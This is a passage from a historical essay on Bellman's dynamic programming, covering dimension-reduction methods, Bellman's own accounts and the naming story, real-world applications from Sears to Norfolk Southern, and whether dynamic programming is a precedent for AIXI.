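Bellman and Dreyfus used several general methods to reduce the number of dimensions. One was to charge a price for a resource instead of keeping track of it. Suppose a planner is loading an aircraft with spare parts, with limits on weight and volume. An ordinary table has an entry for every combination of remaining weight and volume. She can instead put a price on volume, subtract the charge from the value of each part, and solve the problem with weight as the only state variable. If the solution takes up too much space, she raises the price and solves the problem again. With 100 values for each resource, she replaces one table of 10,000 entries with a table of 100 that she may have to recompute ten times.

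Mathematicians call such a price a Lagrange multiplier. It is the same quantity as the shadow price of uranium or of the water behind Massé's dams.

The method can fail when quantities come in whole units. In the earlier example with three activities, three units were available, and the best division gave one to A and two to C. If each unit costs slightly less than 4, the method assigns one unit to A, one to B and two to C, which is four in all. If the price is slightly more than 4, B and C get nothing and the total drops to one. The total can be exactly three only at a price of 4, where B and C each have the same net return with or without their units, and the planner has to pick the right combination from the ties. In other problems the best division isn't among the ties.

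A second method replaced the table with a formula. Instead of 10,000 values, the machine can store the 36 coefficients of a polynomial in two variables, each raised to at most the fifth power. With three variables, 216 coefficients replace a million values. The machine then has to evaluate the formula whenever it needs a value, rather than look the value up. Bellman and Dreyfus (1959), in *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming*, describe this as trading extra computing time, which is expensive, for extra memory, "which does not exist".

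Polynomials work best for smooth functions, and in Bellman's 1953 example the total return was smooth although the decisions were not. A planner should therefore approximate the value function and compute the decisions from it as needed. But value functions are not always smooth. In the steel problem, *f*₂ has a kink where capacity is 80 percent of the stock, because extra capacity beyond that point is useless. A polynomial would round off the kink, and since each stage builds on the one before, the errors could accumulate.

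The growth is slower with polynomials but still exponential. With ten state variables, the same kind of polynomial has about 60 million coefficients.

In 1989 Chee-Seng Chow and John Tsitsiklis proved that no method can remove the curse for every problem in a broad class. They considered discounted problems with *n* continuous state variables and *m* continuous decision variables, and assumed that returns and probabilities don't change too abruptly. Suppose that somebody wants a method that is guaranteed to find every value to within an error of *ε*. For a fixed discount factor, the work in the worst case grows at least in proportion to

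(1/*ε*)²ⁿ⁺ᵐ.

Each state variable counts twice toward the work because the method needs the probability of moving from each present state to each possible next one. With one decision variable, halving the error takes eight times the work if there is one state variable and 128 times if there are three.

This result concerns the hardest problems in the class. A planner whose problem has some special feature, like the proportionality in the steel problem, can do far better. But the result means that faster machines alone would never have made the method routine for problems with many variables, and that Bellman and Dreyfus were right to look for special features.

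### The comparison with linear programming

The steel problem is also a linear programming problem, because its objective and constraints are all linear. Bellman and Dreyfus calculated that thirty periods, with three unknowns in each, would give 90 variables and 120 constraints. They considered this sizable but not formidable for the simplex method, Dantzig's standard procedure for solving linear programs.

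They objected that each run of the simplex method gives the answer for only one starting stock and capacity, whereas their two lists cover every starting point. The contrast is a little unfair, because proportionality also lets a planner using the simplex method do one run for each ratio of starting stock to capacity, rather than one for each pair. But a linear program gives her a schedule rather than a policy, so if a mill burns down in the fourth period, she has to solve the problem again from there.

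The advantage reverses as the number of industries grows. With ten industries, each with its own stock and capacity, the linear program might have around 900 variables over thirty periods. The dynamic program's state would have twenty variables, and a table with 100 values for each would have 10⁴⁰ entries, or roughly 10³⁸ if ratios were used. Linear programming thus suited large problems in which returns were proportional and nothing was random, while dynamic programming could handle chance and the S-shaped returns of 1953, but only with very few state variables.

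Dantzig told an interviewer that he and his colleagues in linear programming couldn't fully rely on digital computers for major problems until 1955, even though they had a client from the first day and designed their method with machines in mind. Bellman had the same machines or none, so the shortage of large computed examples in his papers of 1952 to 1954 doesn't show that he was indifferent to computing.

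### Routine solutions and the structure of policies

Bellman made his strongest public claim about computing in "Dynamic Programming and the Numerical Solution of Variational Problems", published in *Operations Research* in 1957. Klein discusses two passages from it that seem to conflict. Near the beginning, Bellman promises a simple technique for computing solutions routinely, using no mathematics beyond elementary calculus, whether or not the problem is linear or involves chance. Ten pages later, he writes that people are mostly more interested in the structure of policies than in numerical solutions. They want to know how the best policy depends on the initial resources and the length of the process. He thought the mathematics had produced something of value if increasingly complex approximations to the same process all had the same structure.

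The steel problem is a good example of how computing solutions and looking for their common structure went together. The computed ratios of capacity to stock settle at 0.577. Bellman and Dreyfus noticed this in their results and announced that a later paper would show how to predict it. A supporter of the theoretical reading could take the second passage as Bellman's real opinion, but it is hard to see a common structure in approximate solutions without first having them.

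The prediction takes only a few lines. Once the planner is making cars, she puts 0.2*c*₁ into cars, *c*₂ into steel and the remaining 0.8*c*₁ − *c*₂ into the mills. The next stock is 2*c*₂ and the next capacity is 0.32*c*₁ + 0.6*c*₂. If the ratio *x* = *c*₂/*c*₁ is to stay the same from one period to the next, then

*x* = (0.32 + 0.6*x*) / 2*x*, or 2*x*² − 0.6*x* − 0.32 = 0,

which gives *x* = 0.577. The stock then grows by about 15 percent a period. In the earlier phase, before she makes any cars, the same argument gives a ratio of 0.622 and growth of about 24 percent, and the computed path is close to that ratio by the eighth period. So the numbers led to a rule that a manager could use without a computer: build up the industry at one fixed ratio, and in the eighth period switch to making cars at another.

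The word "routine" was premature in 1957. The saving in the steel problem came from its linearity, so it would not have carried over to problems in general. John Danskin's complaint that Bellman too often left the rest to a large enough machine was fair for problems with three or more state variables. Bellman and Dreyfus's 1962 textbook answered much of it. The book contains flow charts and numerical results for allocation, equipment replacement, aircraft and satellite trajectories and feedback control, as well as an appendix on JOHNNIAC. It also gives results for an adaptive process, a kind of problem for which Bellman and Kalaba had given only equations three years earlier. Much of its long chapter on multidimensional problems is about reducing the number of dimensions.

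People therefore did not solve dynamic programming problems numerically right from the start. For 1951 and 1952, Klein describes equations, a rule for choosing targets and a counterexample to it, but no computed value functions. (A planner with estimates for the two targets could have applied the rule by hand.) In 1953 Bellman had computed curves for a problem with one state variable. Regular machine computation seems to have begun around 1956. For the next few years it mostly handled problems with one state variable, or two if some feature of the problem kept the tables small. A general problem with three variables on a fine grid remained out of reach throughout the decade.

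## What Bellman and his colleagues said they were doing

In his autobiography, *Eye of the Hurricane*, Bellman says he came late to large computations because he had grown up looking down on numerical work and first spent years trying to solve his equations by analysis. This fits the view of dynamic programming as idealized theory. But a few lines later he writes that theories "stand or fall, ultimately, upon numbers", which is closer to the applied view.

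He finished the book shortly before his death in 1984, about thirty years after the events. Dreyfus, who selected the passages on dynamic programming, notes that most of the book is much less serious and full of anecdotes and outrageous behaviour. Bellman himself warns that once people know how a discovery turned out, they can easily make the route to it look logical, which he compares to Monday-morning quarterbacking. The dates and motives he gives therefore need checking against documents from the 1950s, where any exist.

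Bellman's short account of how he came to the subject is quite believable. He says he asked Paxson what RAND was interested in and Paxson suggested it, so he was taking up a subject that mattered to his employer. But he mentions no particular military problem, and a suggestion from a friendly colleague is much less than a commission. One of his early successes at RAND was a paper on bluffing, written with David Blackwell, which according to INFORMS was the subject of a *New York Times* article.

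Harold Kushner, a control theorist, had the office next to Bellman's at RAND in the summer of 1965. He thought that Bellman had first gone there to work with talented people on mathematics that already interested him, and that operations research had then seduced him. Kushner said this in a 2004 speech, which appears with those of other prizewinners in AACC's *Richard E. Bellman Control Heritage Award*. (AACC is the American Automatic Control Council.)

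### The name

The best-known passage in the autobiography explains the name "dynamic programming". Bellman says that a Secretary of Defense named Wilson had "a pathological fear and hatred of the word, research" and would turn red and become violent if anyone used it. RAND worked for the Air Force, which answered to Wilson, so Bellman wanted a name that would hide the fact that he was "really doing mathematics". He rejected "planning" without saying why and settled on "programming". He added "dynamic" because it has a precise meaning in physics and because he thought it couldn't be used as an insult. Conversable Economist's *Why is it called dynamic programming* (2022) is a recent retelling.

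The dates don't fit. Bellman places the naming in the autumn of 1950, but Charles Wilson became Secretary of Defense in 1953. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig point out in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, which a reader quotes on PyCoders, that Bellman had already used the term in a paper in 1952. Even 1950 may be too early. Two of Bellman's RAND memoranda from 1951 have "sequential analysis" in their titles, and Klein describes the method in one of them as still unnamed. (Another Charles Wilson, the president of General Electric, took charge of the government's Office of Defense Mobilization in December 1950. Bellman may have confused the two men, or attached a later secretary's reputation to an earlier decision.)

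Some of the background is still sound, since RAND's original contract was for planning, not research. But Americans associated government planning with fascism and communism, and Klein says that RAND's consultants sometimes needed euphemisms for it. This may explain Bellman's unstated reasons for avoiding the word. "Programming" still meant planning, though, so an Air Force officer would have taken "dynamic programming" to mean something like planning over time, which was a fair description of the method. If Bellman chose the name to hide the mathematics, it did so while still making the method's purpose clear.

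Kushner had heard a different version, in which the feared official was an assistant secretary of the Air Force who was about to visit RAND. That would resolve the problem with the dates. But when Kushner asked Bellman about the name, Bellman said he had been trying to upstage George Dantzig's linear programming by adding "dynamic". Kushner thought both motives might be true. Tamer Başar, who won the same prize two years later, repeated both stories, but he took them from the autobiography and from Kushner, so his account isn't independent evidence.

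The dates are consistent with a rivalry with Dantzig, because Bellman had met him and learned about linear programming at RAND in the summer of 1948. But in 2004 Kushner was recalling a conversation that probably took place in the 1960s, and Bellman may have been joking.

None of this helps much in choosing between the two readings. If Bellman did hide his mathematics from an official, it could have been either theoretical or applied, since working out which target to bomb next is mathematics too. In the same passage he says that he was interested in "planning, in decision making, in thinking". If he wanted to outdo Dantzig, he was competing with a planning method, which slightly favours the applied reading, though a pure theorist could be just as keen on a striking name.

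### Stanford or RAND

In 1952 RAND offered Bellman a full-time job, and he had to decide whether to leave Stanford. He had tenure there for another 38 years, a light teaching load and a fine house. He could also have worked on analytic number theory, which he had wanted to do since he was sixteen. But he had concluded that he didn't know enough to do what he wanted in number theory, and that the subject might not be ready either.

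But dynamic programming intrigued Bellman. He saw "a good deal of good analysis" in it, and many applications. He describes the decision as a choice between being a traditional intellectual and being a modern one, who would use his research on "the problems of contemporary society". He thought this modern path was dangerous because he might do too much research and too little application, or the reverse, but he was confident he could balance them.

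This passage can support both readings. Bellman puts the analysis first, and the applications are ones he could foresee, not ones he had already made. Yet he gave up a secure post in pure mathematics for an organization that depended on Air Force contracts. His reasons for resigning are less certain than the resignation itself, because his account may reflect his views in the 1980s. In 1952 the main problem he had worked on for RAND was how to bomb two targets with one aircraft. By the 1980s he had spent years on medicine and biology, and elsewhere in the excerpts he dismisses the "moon boondoggle" and asks why mathematicians can't do more for society.

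Dreyfus describes the same choice as a decision to do applied mathematics, of the kind later known as operations research. Most mathematicians then treated applied work as second-class, and Bellman enjoyed provoking them. When university departments invited him to speak, he would tell them he had chosen applied over pure mathematics because the real world was more challenging and more mathematically demanding.

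Dreyfus knew Bellman well but began working with him only some years after the decision. His account is good evidence that Bellman wanted other mathematicians to see him as an applied mathematician. It also suggests that Bellman valued applications partly for the mathematics they required, a reason a pure mathematician could respect.

### A late convert to numbers

Bellman writes that mathematicians of his generation learned to scorn numerical analysis and to see a numerical solution as "the last resort of an incompetent mathematician". Kushner tells a story that fits. At Los Alamos during the war, physicists asked Bellman to solve some differential equations numerically. His pride wouldn't allow it, and to their surprise he found exact formulas for several of the solutions. The physicists then checked the formulas by trying special cases rather than by reading his derivation. (Kushner wasn't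 at Los Alamos, so he presumably had the story from Bellman.)

According to his autobiography, Bellman's first task in dynamic programming after the move was to make the theory rigorous. He also studied its functional equations, without much enthusiasm. Meanwhile, he and his colleagues Irving Glicksberg and Oliver Gross used the calculus of variations to work on problems in economics and control. They filled hundreds of pages and found that a small change in a problem could completely change its solution. Much of the difficulty came from constraints, which Bellman says were there for economic, engineering and military reasons.

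He mentions the problem of bringing a system back to rest as quickly as possible with a limited force. Suppose a cart stands 100 metres from its target and can speed up or slow down by at most 1 metre per second every second. The fastest schedule is to accelerate for ten seconds and then brake for ten. The same solution can be stated as a policy. At speed *v* the cart needs *v*²/2 metres to stop, so the driver should accelerate until that distance equals the distance left, and then brake.

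The schedule and the policy lead to different actions when something goes wrong. If an early gust of wind holds the cart back, it may have covered only 45 metres after ten seconds and be moving at 9 metres per second. Braking on schedule would then stop it 14.5 metres short. A driver who follows the policy keeps accelerating, because she needs 40.5 metres to stop and has 55 left.

Bellman says that problems like this eventually forced him to think of the solution to a control problem as a policy. He had originally developed the theory "as a tool for stochastic decision processes" and had not planned to use it where nothing was random. He thought he should have seen the connection several years earlier. This is some evidence against the idea that he started with a general theory of decision, because someone with such a theory would probably have noticed sooner that steering is a series of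 decisions. By his own account, he had "stumbled" into the important problems by about 1954, and only then began to choose them systematically.

He says he turned to numerical work after a great deal of "mostly fruitless" analysis of simple models. Inventing algorithms for a computer had not interested him much until he had one to use. He then found that devising a good numerical method took more ability than proving the usual existence and uniqueness theorems, and that the search for numerical answers led back to interesting problems in pure mathematics.

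This admission is more credible than the story about Wilson. By 1984 Bellman believed that the final goal of a scientific theory was to produce numbers, and saying he had always thought so would have flattered him. But the admission is also a conversion story, which is more dramatic if the convert begins as a sceptic. His 1953 paper on computation shows that he exaggerated, because it already contains the remark about theories and numbers in almost the same words.

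Bellman's autobiography is therefore good evidence that he preferred analysis, found numerical work unattractive, and became interested in it only because of the computer. But he said in 1953 that he cared whether anyone could compute the answers, so the autobiography can't establish that he was indifferent to this at the time.

### What colleagues remembered

Bellman's colleagues mostly remembered him as a practical man. In the tribute that Golomb compiled after Bellman's death, Robert Larson and Lotfi Zadeh say he was convinced that mathematics should not be "a beautiful castle with no bridges to the real world". Semyon Meerkov calls his results "always practical and easily applicable", although the method was hard to apply to problems with four state variables. But these are memorial tributes that describe his whole career, including the later work on medicine, so they are little evidence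 of what he wanted in 1950.

Elmer Gilbert, accepting the AACC prize in 1996, said that Bellman had recognized the importance of numerical questions four decades earlier. That would be about 1956, when Bellman and Dreyfus were starting to compute regularly. Gilbert knew Bellman mostly or entirely through his publications, though, so he was judging from what he had read.

Another of the speeches gives a reason to be cautious about Bellman's own account of his ideas. Rufus Isaacs, who worked on games of pursuit at RAND in the 1950s, believed that the principle of optimality was just the one-player version of a principle in his earlier reports. He argued this at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Moscow in 1966. George Leitmann, a friend of both men, had lunch with Bellman that day and found him near tears. In the autobiography, Bellman presents the principle as a name for a technique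 he had found himself using over and over. He may well be right, but by then he had known for eighteen years that Isaacs claimed the principle.

Ronald Howard published policy iteration in 1960. His recollections from 1978, reprinted as *Comments on the Origin and Application of Markov Decision Processes* (Howard, 2002), are evidence of his own aims rather than Bellman's. He says he hadn't known of Bellman's ideas on improving policies, though his adviser might have. His method grew out of a commercial project, but the work was proprietary, so he used artificial examples in print. He later wondered whether the real example would have encouraged more applications.

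By 1978 Howard thought that Markov decision processes, in which the probabilities are known and the next state depends only on the present state and decision, had become "principally the province of mathematicians", and he regretted it. He suspected that academic editors couldn't judge applied work and that firms gave their staff little reason to publish it. As with the gold mines, a made-up example had replaced a client's problem. His case also shows that a method could come to look like pure theory within twenty years, regardless of what its inventor had wanted.

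### Bellman's descriptions by date

Bellman's words from the 1950s are better evidence of his aims than anyone's later memories. The table includes several of his descriptions that Klein quotes from RAND memoranda and journal articles, along with others from Bellman's papers and autobiography.

| Year | Where | How Bellman described the subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1951 | RAND memorandum | A "general class of multi-stage problems", with equations useful for theory and computation |
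| 1953 | Paper on computation | A theory that has to produce numbers |
| 1954 | Survey for mathematicians | A theory for treating mathematical problems |
| 1954 | *Operations Research* | Simple models that might reveal "some metaphysical concept" for use on harder ones |
| 1957 | *Operations Research* | "A simple, readily applicable technique" |
| 1957 | RAND memorandum on missiles | A way to decide how many missiles to use and where to send them |
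| 1984 | Autobiography | Originally a "tool"; with known probabilities, stochastic control is "a new part of pure mathematics" |

The descriptions vary more with the audience than with the date. Bellman wrote about missile decisions for the Air Force and presented a theory to mathematicians. In *Operations Research* he did both. The "metaphysical concept" he hoped for was something like the principle of least action in physics, a single rule from which one can derive many kinds of motion. The paper on computation came before the survey, so he did not start with theory and move on to numbers. That order holds whether he gave the survey as an address in 1953 or, according to an abstract of Bellman (1954), on 2 September 1954.

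None of these descriptions presents dynamic programming as a theory of rational agents. Bellman comes closest when he remarks that he was interested in "thinking", but he wrote that in 1984, six years after publishing *Can Computers Think?* He explains a policy as a rule that tells the decision-maker what to do. He must mean someone who needs advice, such as a commander or a manager, because a perfectly rational agent would have no use for the rule.

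Economists later used dynamic programming to model rational agents. According to Klein, the economists who first used Bellman's methods were also giving advice, mostly with military funding. In 1960 Dale Jorgenson still saw no evidence that a model of explicit maximization would help explain how any actual economy accumulated capital. Macroeconomists began to use dynamic programming systematically for such explanations only after 1971, when Robert Lucas and Edward Prescott published a model of firms that plan their investment in this way.

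## Who put dynamic programming to use

In the late 1950s or soon afterwards, the American retailer Sears, Roebuck began to use a policy calculated by computer to choose which customers should get its catalogues. The consulting firm Arthur D. Little carried out the project for Sears. Ronald Howard took part, and the work led him to policy iteration.

Howard described the team's method in 1978. Each customer was in one of about fifty states and could move to another every season. The return for the season was the profit on her orders minus the cost of the catalogues she received. The team found the best policy by value iteration, the repeated substitution that Bellman had used in his survey. Computers still used vacuum tubes, and the runs were slow but worth their cost.

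The best policy sometimes sacrificed profit this season for profit later. Suppose a catalogue costs $1, an order brings in $10, and nobody orders without a catalogue. A customer who ordered last season has a 50 percent chance of ordering again, while one who didn't has an 8 percent chance. Sending a catalogue to a customer who didn't order last season loses 20 cents on average. But if she orders, she will have a 50 percent chance of ordering again next season. With a discount factor of 0.9, a customer with that chance is worth at least $7.27, because the firm can keep sending her catalogues as long as she keeps ordering. The chance of winning her back is therefore worth 0.08 × 0.9 × 7.27, or 52 cents, which more than covers the loss.

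The team first tried the policy on a selected group of customers whose purchases Sears monitored closely, and Sears later applied it to all customers. The model had predicted that the profitability of the catalogue business would rise by a few percent, or several million dollars a year, and Howard says the results came close to this. He was recalling these events some twenty years later and gives no dates or actual profits, but he does distinguish between the computation, the trial and the adoption. The calculations probably date from before 1957, when he was already writing his thesis.

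The method also required estimates of 5,000 transition probabilities, because there were fifty states and a choice between mailing and not mailing. The team got them from special runs of Sears's Addressograph system, which printed addresses from metal plates. Howard thought the approach would have been impossible without the system.

### Studies delivered and policies adopted

The documents Klein cites are better evidence of what RAND delivered to its military clients than of what officers did with it. A war plan that assigned missiles by the method in Bellman's 1957 memorandum would prove that someone acted on it, but the Air Force is unlikely to have published such a plan. Berman and Clark's simplified account of inventory theory suggests that by 1955 somebody at RAND wanted supply officers to apply the theory, but an officer could have read the account and gone on ordering as before.

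The economists on the Carnegie project on production and stocks wanted a rule that a manager could adopt, and they found one by avoiding the general dynamic programming calculation. Herbert Simon, who was one of them, said in his 1978 Nobel lecture, quoted by Rust, that the problem was formally a dynamic programming problem and that such problems carried "formidable and often intolerable computational burdens". He thought that a planner in this position could find either the best solution for a simplified world or a satisfactory one for a more realistic world.

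Dams have a longer public record. Lamond and Boukhtouta's *Water Reservoir Applications of Markov Decision Processes* reports that about ten years passed between Massé's work and the first published calculation of an optimal reservoir policy. That fits John Little's 1955 study. The published policy covered a single reservoir, but an electricity company may run twenty or more large ones, far too many for a table of values.

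One way round this is to treat all the reservoirs as a single large one. Dynamic programming then gives monthly targets for releases and storage across the whole system, and simpler models divide the work among the dams over shorter periods. The simpler models replace uncertain inflows with forecasts, so they need to be solved again whenever the forecasts change. Lamond and Boukhtouta say that optimization models are widely used where reservoirs serve mainly to generate electricity. They also cite a comparison for the Brazilian system, in which dynamic programming was as reliable as the traditional rules and significantly more profitable.

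When a reservoir has several purposes, farmers want water for irrigation, boats need a certain depth, and people downstream want empty space behind the dam in case of a flood. These groups have to negotiate over how to run the reservoir, and most such systems still operated by fixed rules when Lamond and Boukhtouta wrote. A dynamic program needs a single return to maximize, and a faster computer wouldn't settle the groups' disagreement about what that return should be.

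The hydroelectric record is better evidence than the military record that the dynamic programming of the 1950s was applied operations research, but it does not show when an electricity company first used a computed policy to schedule its water.

### Counting the users

In the 1980s D. J. White began collecting cases in which Markov decision processes had affected real decisions. White (1985), in *Real Applications of Markov Decision Processes*, accepted a study if somebody had implemented its results or the results had influenced a decision. In the first few years of the survey he found few implementations, although more and more people were modelling problems as Markov decision processes.

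White then relaxed the criterion, and *Further Real Applications of Markov Decision Processes* (1988) also included analyses that were only based on real data. An analyst could meet this standard by computing a policy from a company's sales records, even if the company never saw it. *A Survey of Applications of Markov Decision Processes* (1993) made the use of real data one of the headings for classifying papers, which would have little point if every "application" had used real data. So, more than thirty years after Howard's book, a published application could still be an invented example.

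Arizona's road-maintenance system would have met even the stricter criterion. In 1982 Kamal Golabi, Ram Kulkarni and George Way described how the state used a Markov decision process to choose repairs for its 7,400 miles of highway. Roads deteriorate unpredictably, and a cheap repair now may mean an expensive one later, so the problem has the same form as the worn-machine problem. The three men estimated that the system saved $14 million in its first year, nearly a third of what the state spent on preserving its roads.

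Surveys of firms approach the question from the other side, by asking users which techniques they have. van Dam and Tilanus (1984), in *Applications of Mathematical Programming in the Netherlands*, tried in 1982 to reach every Dutch organization outside education that used mathematical programming, by which they meant any technique for solving optimization problems in management. They found these numbers among the 78 users who responded:

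| Technique | Users | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear programming | 67 | 86% |
| Nonlinear programming | 18 | 23% |
| Combinatorial techniques | 18 | 23% |
| Dynamic programming | 10 | 13% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some organizations used several techniques. The share for dynamic programming is also slightly too high, because the sample left out most makers of cattle feed. These companies used linear programming to find the cheapest mix of ingredients, and one software package for this had 57 Dutch users. Van Dam and Tilanus included only six feed companies because their applications were so alike. If the other fifty or so had been in the sample, the share for dynamic programming would have been about 8 percent.

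Ten organizations did use dynamic programming, but the survey doesn't show how much each relied on it. Van Dam and Tilanus also asked recent adopters of linear programming why they had started, and the two main answers were that a new employee had brought it in and that computers and software had become cheaper. Eleven organizations had given up linear programming since 1976, and none could give a satisfactory reason. Adoption of such methods may have depended on having one enthusiastic person on the staff, and a firm might stop using a method when that person left.

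The Dutch survey did not cover simulation, in which an analyst runs a model of an operation many times with random events and observes what happens. Kleijnen (1976), in *Computers and operations research*, cites two sample surveys for the claim that simulation was the technique most used in practice. A later survey of large American industrial firms, *Use of operations research in production management* (1987), found heavy use of regression analysis, linear programming and simulation. *Operations Research Techniques* reports four rounds of questionnaires, from 1973 to 1988, that asked members of the Operations Research Society of America what a practitioner ought to know. The members consistently rated mathematical programming, statistics and simulation as the most important techniques. The questionnaires recorded opinion rather than use, and "mathematical programming" may include dynamic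 programming, as it did for van Dam and Tilanus.

Simulation requires less from a manager than dynamic programming does. She can try a policy, see how it performs and change it without writing down a complete list of states or a single measure of success, though she learns only about the policies she tries. Kleijnen expected "what if" questions of this kind to replace what he called unrealistic optimization exercises.

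Inventory control was one of the original problems of dynamic programming, but by 1976, according to Kleijnen, practical software for managing stocks instead used heuristics, common-sense methods with no guarantee of the best answer. Two years later, Simon said there was some agreement that formal procedures for calculating when and how much to reorder had significantly reduced the stocks held by American firms. Both accounts can be true, because storekeepers had the two-number rule before Arrow, Harris and Marschak wrote about it, and a firm can set the two numbers sensibly without solving a Bellman equation.

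### Rust's three explanations

By 2018 economists were using dynamic programming throughout their field to describe how people and firms behave, but Rust, who had not made a systematic survey, had trouble finding anyone who used it to make better decisions. Among the people he asked, Amazon's chief economist said he couldn't discuss the matter, and the chief risk officer of the investment company BlackRock knew of no use on his side of the business.

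Rust considers three explanations. People and firms may already act as if they had solved their dynamic programs, having learned good policies by trial and error, and so don't need the mathematics. They may be making poor decisions because they have never heard of the method or can't apply it. Or their problems may be too complicated for anyone to formulate and solve, partly because of the curse of dimensionality. He rejects the first explanation and thinks the other two are more likely.

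His evidence against the first includes an American company that stored and resold about 9,000 steel products. Its buyers had to decide every day whether to order more of each product, as wholesale prices kept changing. George Hall and Rust modeled this as a dynamic program. The best policy is the Navy's two-number rule, except that both numbers fall as the price of steel rises. When steel is expensive, the company might let its stock of one product drop to 10 tonnes and then order enough to bring it back up to 40. When steel is cheap, it might restock to 200 tonnes as soon as it has only 60 left. With 50 tonnes in the warehouse, it would buy nothing at the high price and 150 tonnes at the low one.

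Solving for all the products together would need about 18,000 state variables, since each product has its own stock and price. Hall and Rust instead solved 9,000 separate problems with two variables each. At 100 values per variable, this replaces a table of 10³⁶⁰⁰⁰ entries with 9,000 tables of 10,000 entries, or 90 million in all. The separation is valid only if the products do not compete for warehouse space or money, which Hall and Rust judged to be approximately true of the company.

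They then simulated what it would have earned between 1997 and 2004. Even with a fixed markup on sales, the rule would have raised profits by 12 to 29 percent, depending on the product, mainly because it bought more steel when prices were low. The company never adopted the rule, so these gains are hypothetical. But if the simulation is roughly right, the company's buyers were not acting as if they had solved the problem.

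This example is also evidence that the curse of dimensionality is not the only obstacle to using dynamic programming. The computation was manageable once Hall and Rust noticed that the products could be separated. The company's more basic problem was that its salespeople could see what each item of steel had cost in the past, but not what it would cost to replace, which they needed to know to set a price. This replacement cost is a shadow price, which Rust calculates from the value function.

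In his conclusion, Rust mainly blames the difficulty of finding out what the problem is. People may not know exactly what they are trying to maximize, or may be unable to explain it to an adviser, and a precise solution to the wrong problem is of little use to them. Howard had been more hopeful in 2002, when he added a note to his recollections saying that shops' electronic records could now supply in moments the probabilities once laboriously obtained from Addressograph plates, and that this permitted routine use of Markov decision processes. But a firm cannot learn what it wants from data on what its customers do, and sixteen years later, when data were even more plentiful, Rust still found few examples.

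### Firms that acted on the answers

Rust's most successful example is a pay plan. A contact lens company paid its 87 sales agents a salary plus a commission on sales between a quarterly quota and a ceiling. Agents had little reason to try if they were far below the quota near the end of a quarter, and none once they had reached the ceiling. Good sales could also raise an agent's future quota. Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair modelled each agent as someone solving a dynamic program, whose choices depended partly on sales so far and the time left in the quarter. They used monthly sales to estimate how each agent weighed income against effort, then looked for a plan that would earn the company more once the agents had adjusted to it.

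The company thought individual plans would damage morale, so in January 2009 it introduced a single plan for everyone, without quotas or ceilings. Its revenue rose by about $12 million a year, or 9 percent. Rust concedes that a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but he points out that the rise came during a deep recession, which should have pushed sales down.

In this case dynamic programming worked as a theory of rational agents. The mathematics predicted what sensible people would do under various pay plans, and the agents were not given a computed policy to follow. Dynamic programming as an idealized theory thus had a practical success, but more than half a century after Bellman began.

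The railway company Norfolk Southern used the method more directly, to plan a fleet of over 2,000 locomotives. New ones cost well over $2 million each, so a fleet that is only 1 percent too large ties up more than $40 million, while one that is too small delays trains. The company had previously used a simple statistical formula to estimate how many it needed. Warren Powell and his colleagues built a detailed simulation of the railway and used it to approximate the value function, since no table could list every arrangement of the locomotives. The simulation took years to develop and calibrate. Norfolk Southern then used the system for several years to set the size of its fleet, including how far to cut it in the recession and expand it in 2010. Rust cites no figure for the effect on profits.

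A Korean car-rental company went only as far as a trial. It replaced its cars after about 2.7 years, and Sungjin Cho and Rust calculated that it should keep them roughly twice as long and rent the older ones at a discount. They predicted profits would rise by 18 to 140 percent, depending on the model of car. The company kept cars longer at four rural branches and took 20 percent off the price of those more than two years old. Average rental revenue at these branches was 12 percent higher than at six branches that made no changes. The result is encouraging, but ten branches is a small sample, and the discount might have brought in customers whether or not the replacement policy was right.

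These successes all concern one well-defined part of a business. Rust thinks dynamic programming has the best prospects there, and that managers will accept it more readily if they can overrule its recommendations. Sears had used it in the same way, to decide who got a catalogue, while managers ran the rest of the business.

### Uses that the surveys miss

White could count only the applications he could find, and successful users often had reason to keep theirs secret. In 1978 Howard knew of just one other significant application of Markov decision processes, in trading metals futures, and that was proprietary too. The problem affected the whole field. *Applied Optimization*, a 1976 survey, started from the "conventional wisdom" that professional journals never presented examples of applied optimization. Military uses are even harder to count, because both the problem and the decision can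 be secret. Powell has said that his group's applications of approximate dynamic programming included work for the air force, but that doesn't show what anyone decided as a result.

Questionnaires can also overstate use. Sixteen of the organizations that returned van Dam and Tilanus's form turned out not to use mathematical programming. They had thought the term meant any computer programming for a mathematical problem.

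Other users may not know that they are using dynamic programming. Rust's simplest example is satellite navigation, which finds the fastest route. The problem has the same form as the aircraft's climb, with road junctions in place of altitudes and speeds. If every such journey counts as a use, people act on computed policies all the time, although few would report it in a survey of operations research.

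Airline pricing is harder to classify. A seat sold cheaply today can't be sold next week to a business traveller who would pay more, so the best price depends on the seats left and the days remaining. Rust found a large academic literature that treats this problem as a dynamic program, and an industry worth more than $10 billion a year that sells pricing systems to airlines and hotels. He knew of no company in that industry that definitely used dynamic programming. Yet Kevin Williams found that one airline's fares on several routes closely matched those from a dynamic programming model. The airline's software may have been solving a Bellman equation or using rules of thumb that produced similar prices.

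## Whether it is a precedent for AIXI

A defender of AIXI who wanted to cite Bellman could argue like this:

1. Dynamic programming began as a theory that ignored the limits of computers.
2. It later guided working systems.
3. AIXI is also a theory that ignores the limits of computers.
4. So AIXI may one day guide working systems too.

No defender of AIXI seems to have argued exactly this. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) name Bellman among eight thinkers whose ideas come together in AIXI's formula. But to explain the use of an agent that nobody can run, they compare it to minimax, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Defenders of unbounded analysis, which studies problems by assuming unlimited computing power, tend to cite chess.

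The conclusion is also very weak, because almost any theory "may" prove useful. A single success would support it even if most theories of this kind had proved useless, and people remember the successes. To support a stronger conclusion, the defender has to show that AIXI shares whatever made dynamic programming useful.

### Perfect chess

Shannon's procedure for perfect play is a backward calculation like Bellman's, with an opponent added. It starts from finished games and works back, choosing at each position the move after which the opponent's best reply does the least damage. If every position has thirty legal moves, looking six moves ahead (three by each player) requires considering 729 million lines of play. A game of eighty moves has about 10¹¹⁸ possible lines.

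A procedure may clarify what a problem consists of even if nobody can carry it out. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because a player's move doesn't follow from the position the way each step of a sum follows from the one before. Poe had noticed a real difficulty, but a machine doesn't need to know the opponent's reply if it can consider every possible reply. Anyone who understands the search tree can see this without a computer.

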